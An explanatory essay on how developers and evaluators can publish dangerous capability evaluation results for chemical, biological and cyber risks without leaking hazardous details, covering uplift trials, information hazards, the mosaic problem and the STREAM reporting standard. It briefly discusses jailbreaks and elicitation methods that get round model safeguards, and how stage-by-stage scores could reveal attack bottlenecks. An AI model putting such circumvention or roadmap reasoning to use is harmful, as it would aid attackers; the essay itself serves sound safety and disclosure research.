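# Publishing dangerous capability evaluation results without leaking hazardous details

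## Dangerous capability evaluations and the disclosure problem

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The most common tests concern chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and some developers also test whether their models could greatly speed up AI research. AI companies test their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run further tests. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve developers with published safety policies as of April 2026. These policies are mostly if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model's tested capability passes a stated threshold.

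Developers publish some of what they find in dangerous capability evaluations. Deciding how much to publish is difficult because readers can't judge a result reported with too little detail, while too much detail could help someone cause the harm being tested for. National statistical agencies have faced a related problem for decades, and have developed methods for publishing figures about a population while keeping each person's or firm's answers secret. Some of those methods may carry over to AI evaluation, but others probably do not.

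Every evaluation rests on a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what route, and which model capabilities would help them. A test designed around an amateur with a science degree is poor evidence of how much a model would help a well-funded team of specialists. Zhang found that developers' policies vary a lot in how they describe the attacker. One specifies the attacker's education, budget and time, others use only a label such as "terrorists", and some leave the attacker out.

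### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED) for an international network of government AI testers, gives a harmless example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Readers want to know how the model would do on other questions of the same sort, so ISED gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A rival model that scored 87 might therefore be no better. Readers also need details about the questions. For example, if one asks who is currently Prime Minister of Canada, they need to know when the evaluators wrote the test, because the right answer changes over time.

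Benchmarks are easy to repeat and to compare across companies, but they are weaker evidence of what a person could achieve in practice. Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because benchmark questions omit much of the complexity of real work. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once many score near the top, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls saturation.

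In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and work with the model at length to find out how much it can help them. The same format works for benign goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a trial in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise.

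Such results depend heavily on who takes part. In the adversarial exercises for the same system card, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third scored it 0. Red-teaming also tends to lack a comparison with people working without the model. Seven of nine participants in the crop exercise thought the task impossible without the model, but all five teams had it, so the exercise didn't test this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports in general for rarely measuring what motivated people could manage with ordinary tools.

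An uplift trial measures uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with ordinary tools such as web search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, which describes a controlled trial comparing a group that has access to the model with a group that doesn't. As a harmless example, suppose sixty people who have never repaired a bicycle gear try to fix one. Thirty of them, chosen at random, can use the model and the web, and the other thirty can use only the web. If 18 succeed with the model and 12 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. With groups this small, a gap of that size could still be due to chance.

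A March 2026 trial described by Zhang found that novices with several language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search alone. Trials like this come closest to answering the question people care about, but they are slow to run and sensitive to the choice of participants, tasks and time limits. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had selection problems even on a harmless subject, in its experiments on how much AI tools speed up software developers. It suggested shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more participants would comply.

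All of these tests measure only the abilities that testers manage to bring out of the model. Using prompting, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Anthropic, for instance, ran its red-teaming and uplift trials mainly on an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. A low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

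### Where the results appear

Most results reach the public in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests. The periodic risk report, a newer kind of document, covers all of a company's models and assesses their capabilities together with the safeguards around them. Under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months.

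Outside bodies also publish evaluation results. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tests models for biological risk before release and has published reports separately from the developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also reviews developers' own reports, and its staff had a private version of Anthropic's report for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of five models in May 2024. Ho and Berg note that such outside evaluations sometimes omit the models' names, which is already a form of withholding.

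Ho and Berg looked at eight companies in June 2025 and found no information on whether four of them had tested for biological risk.

### Why disclosure is hard

Suppose a company announces that its new model gives amateurs little help with some dangerous task. The public, customers and governments mostly cannot rerun the test to check this, and the company has a motive to find that the model helps little, since an alarming result brings extra safety requirements. To judge the claim, readers need to know what the test measured, who took part, how it was scored and how uncertain the result is.

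Evaluators also need outside readers, because the methods are young and outsiders catch mistakes that a test's designers have missed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting checklist designed to support that kind of review. ISED's guidance likewise treats openness as the default and withholding as an exception that needs a reason.

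Would-be attackers can also read published evaluation results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two dangers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads, as when a published test question contains part of a recipe. An attention hazard is a risk created by pointing people to a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, which a report can do even if it contains no technical details.

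Before publishing a detail, evaluators can ask how much it would change a fair reader's confidence in the result and how much it would help an attacker. Many details, such as the number of participants, the confidence interval and the range of possible scores, matter a lot to the reader and hardly at all to the attacker, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Details that matter to both are harder to decide on.

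Nobody can interpret a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, yet *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capability could be sensitive to share. Many of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods made public, but there was no consensus. As a compromise, the Forum suggested publishing something more abstract, such as the number of hours spent on elicitation.

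### How statistical agencies face the problem

A statistical agency that promises to keep each firm's annual takings confidential can break that promise even if it publishes only totals. If a county has two bakeries and the agency reports their combined takings as 900, an owner who knows she took 500 can subtract and learn that her competitor took 400.

The disclosure problem arises when someone has a duty to publish results from a secret dataset and an adversary already knows something. In the United States, federal law generally forbids agencies to share data in a form that could identify the people or organisations behind it. Publishing only totals does not remove the risk, even when the groups are not tiny. According to the National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024), disclosure is a matter of degree, because every additional statistic from a confidential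 dataset leaks a little information and enough of them together can expose the underlying records. The National Academies add that any measure of this risk makes sense only relative to a threat model. The same is true for evaluation reports.

The methods that agencies use against this go by the name of disclosure avoidance. Four of them matter most here.

- Suppression means leaving out or blacking out particular values or passages; in a text, people call it redaction.
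- Coarsening means publishing less precisely, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges.
- Noise infusion means changing the data or the published figures by random amounts, a practice that a 2026 order has put in dispute at the United States census.
- Tiered access means giving different audiences different amounts of detail under different conditions.

At first sight, AI evaluation looks very similar. The evaluator also holds secret data (test questions, transcripts, scores), has some obligation to report, and faces an adversary with outside knowledge.

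### Individual facts and aggregate findings

A statistical agency protects facts about individual respondents but wants the aggregate known. For example, it might publish a county's total while hiding the figures for a single bakery. An evaluator may need to hide the aggregate finding itself, and this large difference affects how far any of the agency's methods can carry over.

In an invented trial, forty volunteers attempt a task labelled stage A, twenty with a model and twenty without. An agency would worry about revealing whether volunteer 7 succeeded, but an attacker wouldn't care about that. An attacker might want to know that 17 of 20 succeeded with the model and 3 of 20 without it, which is also what the trial was designed to measure. Methods that blur individual results while leaving the totals roughly intact would therefore protect the wrong information, and blurring the totals enough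 to hide them would leave little to report.

The contrast is only partial. Evaluators also hold the kind of secrets the agency does, such as individual test questions and participants' identities, and an alarming aggregate result does not always need to be kept secret. Anthropic states publicly that it treats its recent models as having passed the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum generally recommends publishing high-level findings, except those that confirm a specific new threat or an exploitable weakness in a model.

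The Forum reports that some experts think a claim that a model lacks a capability calls for more openness, partly because there is less to hide. If a model has crossed a threshold, however, evaluators may publish little beyond an overall risk level. The amount of detail then depends on the result, so a reader who knows the rule can learn something when an evaluator suddenly stops publishing details. Agencies can face the same problem, but they can usually write rules that don't depend on whether the news is good or bad.

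### Reasons for withholding

Public safety is only one reason to withhold information. Anthropic's policy lists public safety, legal compliance, intellectual property and personal privacy as grounds for redacting risk reports. ISED adds keeping the test usable, a reason unrelated to harm or money.

Withholding details for public safety is meant to keep them from attackers, and may be necessary only for a time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a model's vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Trade secrecy is meant to keep information such as training methods from competitors who might copy it. Legal reasons for withholding information include contracts, export controls and national security restrictions, as well as cases in which sharing a document would weaken a company's right to treat it as confidential.

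Test integrity is a separate concern because it can be compromised without anyone intending harm. Benchmark questions posted on the web may end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the test. This can happen with benchmarks on any subject. ISED proposes keeping part of every benchmark private, and probably a large part, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

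Readers have good reason to care which motive is behind an omission, because developers can cite safety for omissions that it does not explain. Ho and Berg found an example in the 2025 model card for Claude Opus 4. In one uplift trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the card set a threshold of concern at five times that baseline, or 125%. This might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card did not give the range of possible scores. It is hard to see how disclosing that range could help an attacker.

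Commercial and safety motives for redaction are sometimes hard to separate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A competitor would call that trade secrecy, while someone who thinks AI progress is already dangerously fast might call it public safety, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision. Without most of that evidence, readers will find it hard to know how far to trust the conclusions.

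Anthropic has committed to disclosing the existence of every redaction in its risk reports and to trying to give a brief justification for each, though it warns that many of these will be very general. In the contents list of its first risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic marked one appendix only as redacted, with no title. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August edition as more candid than he had expected, presuming that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it."

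## What an evaluation report can reveal to a would-be attacker

The case for redacting a passage depends on what an attacker could do with it. Biosecurity researchers have long debated the same question about scientific papers, and most of their distinctions also apply to evaluation reports.

### Types of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without the details. Bostrom counts proof that something is possible as an idea hazard, because people are more likely to copy an achievement once they know someone has managed it. An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public, because an attacker has to search through countless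 ways of doing harm for a good one, and a list of what experts worry about most shortens the search.

Bostrom's other three types of information hazard matter less here. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, an evocation hazard from vivid wording, and a signalling hazard from what a message reveals about its sender. Signalling could still affect evaluation, because a company that publishes an alarming result may look more reckless than one that never ran the test.

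A report can inform an attacker in three ways. It can state a dangerous fact directly, it can supply other facts from which the attacker infers the dangerous one, often with outside knowledge, or it can draw attention to information the attacker could have found elsewhere but wouldn't have known to look for. Deleting a passage prevents direct disclosure. To prevent inference, an editor has to guess what else the attacker knows, and a conspicuous deletion can itself attract attention.

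Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the danger of a fact depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know the easily discovered facts, so sharing those adds little risk. But even an easy fact may be worth withholding if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would not have found it on their own. They consider a fact more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is widely available, was hard to discover, or can substitute for something the attacker lacks. They also warn that the hazard can change as techniques become cheaper.

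The table below sorts the parts of an evaluation report on this basis. Several parts fit more than one type, so the table gives the main types for each.

| Part of the report | Type of hazard | Main route to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answer keys | Data | Direct disclosure |
| Model transcripts | Data | Direct disclosure |
| Threat model's list of steps | Idea | Direct disclosure, attention |
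| Scores by step | Attention | Inference |
| Elicitation methods | Data or idea | Direct disclosure |
| Name of the weakest-guarded model | Data | Direct disclosure |
| Fact that a model crossed a threshold | Idea, attention | Attention |

### What each part gives away

A benchmark on weapons or cyberattacks may contain detailed questions with correct answers, and ISED advises evaluators not to release such sets publicly. The answers are usually more dangerous than the questions because specialists have checked them, which saves an attacker from having to sort good sources from bad. The questions alone reveal less, but they still show which problems specialists thought worth asking about. ISED suggests publishing a description of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, possibly with invented sample questions.

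A red-teaming transcript contains the model's answers and a specialist's follow-up questions. Graders' comments can be just as sensitive, because a note on why the model's advice would fail may also show how to correct it. A transcript may therefore be unsafe to publish even if the model did badly.

Threat models often divide a harmful project into steps. A general list may reveal little that isn't in a textbook, but a detailed one can amount to a project plan, especially if it shows where past attempts failed. Defenders have good reasons to write such lists. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework that the National Academies developed at the request of the US Department of Defense and other agencies. One of its uses is to identify bottlenecks and barriers in synthetic biology.

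Scores for each stage of a project can help an attacker, even though they are only percentages. Suppose a project has four stages, all of them required, and evaluators measure how often people complete each stage with web search only and with the model.

| Stage | Web search only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% |
| B | 15% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 72% |
| D | 75% | 75% |
| All four | 6% | 28% |

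Each figure in the bottom row is the product of the figures above it, assuming the stages are independent. A reader who sees only that row learns that the model makes success more than four times as likely. The full table also lets a reader infer that stage B was the bottleneck and that the model largely removes it. The improvement at stage B alone would raise the total to 25%. An attacker would also see that the model doesn't help with stage D, and might look for a human specialist for that stage. The same rows would help a developer decide which requests its model should refuse, so leaving them out has a real drawback.

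Attackers can reuse some elicitation methods. ISED warns that publishing everything about a test of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, would give the public a step-by-step playbook. Anyone with an account can copy a prompt, but further training usually requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Details about further training therefore matter most for models that anyone can download.

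Evaluators who compare several models may find that one has much weaker safeguards than the rest. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian think it generally safe to mention that some companies selling made-to-order DNA screen their orders poorly, but they would treat a list of those companies as an information hazard. An evaluator could likewise report that one of five models did badly without naming it. Withholding the name protects less if an attacker can try all five in an afternoon, and it also keeps customers from choosing a safer model.

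The bare fact that a model crossed a threshold contains no technical detail, but it may persuade an attacker that the model is worth trying. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews on information hazards published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one of eleven biosecurity experts recalls that in the early 1940s the possibility of an atomic bomb was among the most closely guarded secrets. This applies less to AI, because Anthropic already says publicly that it treats its recent models as having passed a threshold, and each similar announcement adds less. News of an unfamiliar kind of danger would add more. Bakerlee and Alexanian similarly think it is fairly safe to discuss language models' ability to explain well-known threats, which they distinguish from the ability to come up with new ones. Withholding the result may not hide it, since readers can draw conclusions from silence.

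### Harmless pieces that combine

An editor who checks a report one passage at a time can still let too much through, because facts that are harmless separately can be harmful together (the mosaic problem). Suppose a developer's report lists stages A to D without any scores. A university benchmark shows that models have become much better at questions on topic 7. A conference speaker mentions that people get stuck at stage B because they don't understand topic 7. An outside evaluator reports that one company's model almost never refuses questions on that topic. Anyone who puts these together knows which model to use and what to use it for, although no single source disclosed this.

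Lewis and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous while many of the others are unknown, so a fact can become more hazardous when other people publish related ones. This makes it difficult to set a permanent list of safe topics. It also weakens the defence that every detail is already public, because an attacker may not have found and combined those details.

American courts faced this problem in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article about the hydrogen bomb that the activist Howard Morland had compiled from public sources. The Department of Energy argued that the material was secret anyway, under a doctrine that treats certain nuclear information as classified from the moment anyone creates it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin temporarily barred publication.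 He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work.

The courts never settled the question. Other people published similar material during the appeal, and the government dropped its case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*), and the magazine printed the article.

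It is hard to say who was right. If an activist could assemble the pieces, a government's weapons scientists presumably could too, in which case the ban protected little. But assembling them took time and judgement that a reader of the finished article would not have needed. By suing, the government also signalled that Morland's article was worth reading. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

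An evaluator who combines scattered findings into one clear summary of how models help at each stage is in a position similar to Morland's, even if every sentence in it comes from a public source.

### The roadmap argument

The main argument for withholding detailed results is that they could become an "uplift roadmap" that shows an attacker where a model would help most. That would require a reader who has the intent and ability to cause harm, learns something new from the report, and had been held back by not knowing it.

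Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a would-be attacker reads the report, a 30% chance that this reader learns something new, and a 20% chance that the new information removes an obstacle. Multiplying these guesses gives a 0.6% chance that publication helps the attacker, which might be acceptable for a minor harm but far too high for a catastrophe.

Sceptics doubt that many readers are capable of misusing what they read. One expert in the 80,000 Hours interviews argues that an adversary able to exploit advances in biotechnology can probably understand the existing literature, while someone without the skills would struggle to use a new idea. Another suspects that much of the concern is overblown if malicious people don't try very hard, but admits to having no good numbers. A third, however, thinks the field underestimates bad actors.

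There is some evidence that terrorists read scientific publications. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader began a biological weapons programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical literature. The planned large-scale attack never happened, so the case gives some support to both sides.

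A large measured uplift means that the model supplies some of the skill that unskilled people lack. The sceptics assume that these people will stay unskilled, so their argument is weakest for the reports with the most alarming results.

Even a capable reader may learn nothing new from a report. Another expert points out that people rediscover ideas independently all the time, and that anyone with access to a public model can test it themselves. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that rediscovery can take a long time. Darwin, for example, arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, although the idea seemed obvious to others once they had heard it.

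Bakerlee and Alexanian also give the example of a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that people will discuss widely in 10 years if nobody publishes it sooner. Publishing it today increases exposure from 20 years to 30, which raises the risk from that design by half. They describe this as adding 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but on their assumptions it raises the total by 2.5% of its original value, for example from 4% to 4.1%.

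Delaying publication probably matters less for most evaluation scores than for elicitation methods that might also work on later models. A score describes one model, which its developer may replace within months, and users can find out roughly what the model does by trying it.

Public information can also be new to a particular attacker. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which the same al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how simple they were to produce. One of the 80,000 Hours experts, though, thinks exciting stories about weapons made in a garage are more likely to inspire an attacker than an honest account of the cost, the delays and the chance of getting caught. If so, a sober report that a model gives little help might discourage someone.

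The sceptics' best point is that what stops people is often something other than a lack of written information. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down. The same expert adds that virologists need decades of specialised training to work with a single family of viruses. Lewis and colleagues agree that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier, but think that information can sometimes replace other resources. Evaluators run uplift trials to find out whether a model's advice does this. It would be odd to run such a trial and then assume, when deciding what to publish, that advice never removes an obstacle. The sceptics' objection works fairly well for a report with one overall score, which doesn't identify the obstacle, but is much less convincing for a report with scores by stage.

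Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found what they believed was a new type of a known toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence, so fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. An evaluator's mistake could also go uncorrected if others lack the details to check it, whether it makes a model look too dangerous or too safe.

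Several of the 80,000 Hours experts think the field is already too secretive. One believes a few people have gained a great deal of influence by holding information that others can't see. This expert suspects that those people's threat models contain severe mistakes, but can't check. Another complains that the US government withholds some dangerous sequences from the companies that screen DNA orders, even though they need to recognise these sequences.

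Evaluators have to decide what to publish without much hard evidence about the risks. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a workshop report, includes an account by James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, which had worked with Microsoft to test whether AI-designed proteins could get past DNA screening. The companies asked reviewers what they could safely publish, and the reviewers disagreed widely. The text kept shrinking until everyone was satisfied, which gave the most cautious reviewers outsized influence. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were dangerous. Another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, said his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily, possibly because it had asked them to focus on concrete,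 immediate risks.

RAND's *Living Framework* offers a more structured method. Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a matrix combines the scores to place the project in one of four risk categories. Projects in the higher categories may go ahead with limits on publishing methods or data, or in rare cases may have to stop. The scores are still reviewers' opinions, but the matrix makes it easier to see where they disagree.

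### The drug-discovery paper of 2022

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a paper on how software for designing medicines could also propose poisons. In less than six hours, software from the drug-discovery company where Urbina and Ekins worked generated 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold, including some known chemical weapons. The team did not make or test any of them.

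Urbina and his co-authors were unsure whether to publish. He told The Verge that they had found no discussion of this misuse in the literature and wanted to get ahead of it, but didn't want to give bad actors the idea. They published the general finding and withheld details of the method, which they made available to the journal's reviewers.

The published version contained even less detail than intended. According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss laboratory approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut further details. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins recalls that it was hard to include enough information to avoid being too vague. The company has never shared the molecules, although people emailed to ask for them. Ekins does not explain who they were or why they asked.

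These cuts reduced what the paper disclosed directly but could do little to stop the idea itself from spreading. The paper's main message was that this kind of misuse is easy, and news organisations around the world repeated it.

Some critics thought there had been little to protect. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that almost anyone in the field already knew such software could be misused, and that a shortage of new poisons was not holding attackers back. He worried more that public alarm would lead to rules that slowed useful research without making anyone safer. *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil's essay for Asimov Press, makes a similar point about the practical barriers between a design and a weapon, and criticizes the press coverage as exaggerated.

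Outside experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* disagreed. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, said that past weapons programmes had often failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. Elana Fertig, a computational cancer researcher, thought the software could still speed up the process. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, thought the team had been right to stop once it had shown a potential threat.

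According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review article, the paper's experiment showed only how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the new molecules were toxic. That seems right, and the lack of evidence of toxicity limits how much an attacker could have gained from the list.

The critics' claim that the idea was obvious is less convincing. Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors wrote that they had never thought of it before the invitation, even though their company drew on decades of experience with computers in medical research. If specialists like these had missed it, the paper probably warned some of their colleagues. It may also have given the idea to a few people who would misuse it.

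In his later slides, Ekins says publication drew more people into discussions of misuse, but asks whether the work should have been published at all. He recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting such work. Lewis and colleagues also favour deciding early where possible, because a public argument over whether to release a finding draws attention to it.

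## What readers need to believe a result, and what standards and law require

Suppose two developers, North and South, test their models on an invented task called stage A, and both publish the same sentence: "The model scored [redacted], and we conclude that it gives novices little help." North is hiding a score of 85%, which its managers have decided not to worry about. South is hiding a score of 25%, which would be reassuring except that the test had only twelve questions. Readers can't tell from the published sentence that North is hiding a dangerous finding and South a weak test.

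Publishing the scores would help, and so would publishing a few facts that neither company has a safety reason to hide. If South stated the number of questions, readers would know that the test was too short for any score to mean much. Three right answers out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate from about 9% to 53% (a 95% confidence interval), whereas 30 out of 120 would narrow the range to between 18% and 33%. If North had to state a pass mark it had set before the test, and whether the model scored above or below that mark, the company would have to admit the problem or lie.

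A reporting standard mostly makes it harder to mislead people by leaving things out. Lying is still possible, and punishing false statements requires a law.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Medicine has a similar list, the CONSORT guidelines, for reports of clinical trials.

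| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who the attacker is, which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, how far the graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, safeguards switched on, prompts and tools |
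| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release |

Graders give each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. A report must contain everything on a short list of essentials to earn half a mark, and must also contain all or most of a longer list to earn a full mark. On the uncertainty criterion, for example, a confidence interval is enough for half a mark, but a full mark also requires the number of times the evaluators ran the test. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 apply to a single test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent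 scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every criterion that applies.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. South could earn full marks by describing its twelve-question test thoroughly, and the description would show readers that they should ignore the result. STREAM also requires the information to appear in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a public benchmark must include the human scores rather than refer readers to the benchmark's original paper. STREAM doesn't yet cover red-teaming or uplift trials, though its appendix gives some preliminary advice on trials, which is to report how the evaluators chose the task and whether specialists helped design it.

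### Which details are hazardous

Most of the criteria concern facts that are of little use to an attacker, such as the answer format. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct option per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The newer model's progress showed only in the harder version. OpenAI stated which version it had used but not how the choice might affect the scores, though SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

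Human scores are similarly harmless to publish and may matter even more. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added the scores of human experts. These came from published papers, so leaving them out of the report had no safety benefit. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of one test.

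Publishing pass marks also carries little hazard, provided that evaluators set them in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. Real laboratory work is harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the capability, while a higher score means only that more tests are needed. The developer registers this interpretation with an outside body before testing. Otherwise, a company whose model scored 63% could easily find reasons why the pass mark should have been 65%.

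Sample questions, threat models and elicitation methods are more hazardous to publish. STREAM asks for at least one question with an answer, but lets developers black out major parts of both. It also asks for the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capabilities that would help. In its sample text, the attackers are a small group with no more than a science degree and about $15,000. That is enough for readers to judge whether a test suits the threat, and it gives attackers only facts they already know about themselves. The sample text also mentions, in general terms, the sort of work that holds such people back. A developer that ranked these obstacles would be publishing something closer to the table of scores by stage that an attacker could use.

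Elicitation is the hardest of the three to report safely, because the same details are useful to readers and to attackers. To get full marks under STREAM, a developer has to describe its prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training in detail. STREAM allows developers to leave out sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for the work.

### How three model reports scored

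In October 2025, three of STREAM's authors graded that spring's model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard. For most tests, two of them graded separately, and all three then met to settle any differences. Before finalising the grades, they invited the companies to object.

No report came close to satisfying all the criteria. OpenAI's report satisfied, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's satisfied at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

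The three companies did better collectively. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 of those were met in full. For example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human scores, which the other two gave. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published without apparent trouble.

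None of the reports met the other seven criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* discusses three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Safety or trade secrecy might at least partly explain why the reports omit the first two, but they are much less plausible explanations for the third. A company could write that it would have raised its risk rating if the model had beaten human experts on two particular tests, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from that statement.

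A more sympathetic explanation is that companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't easily reduce this to a rule beforehand. The paper suggests that developers publish examples of results that would raise their estimate of the risk, while remaining free to revise the list. This seems reasonable, because a company that later changed its mind would at least have to explain why.

The graders applied their own standard to reports that companies wrote before it existed. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies would probably have done worse. The grades are also a poor guide to current reports, because developers have released many models since the spring of 2025. The authors' impression was that model reports were becoming more detailed over time.

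### Why a claim of inability needs more detail

An evaluator can show that a model can do stage A with a few well-checked successes. Showing that it can't is harder, because a model might fail a test for many reasons other than inability. The testers may have written poor prompts, withheld a tool that any real user would have, or allowed only one attempt. The model may have given the right answer in the wrong format.

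*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of how much the testing method can change a score. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow for several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking these cases and adds that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities. However, Meta's tests had not shown that the model lacked them.

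Hasty testing weakens a claim that a model lacks a capability more than a claim that it has one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose readers initially think a model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it. A careful test detects the capability in 95% of the models that have it, and a hasty test in only 40%. Both tests wrongly detect it in 5% of the models that lack it. The table gives the probability that the model has the capability, given each test's result.

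| Result | Careful test | Hasty test |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 95% | 89% |
| Model fails | 5% | 39% |

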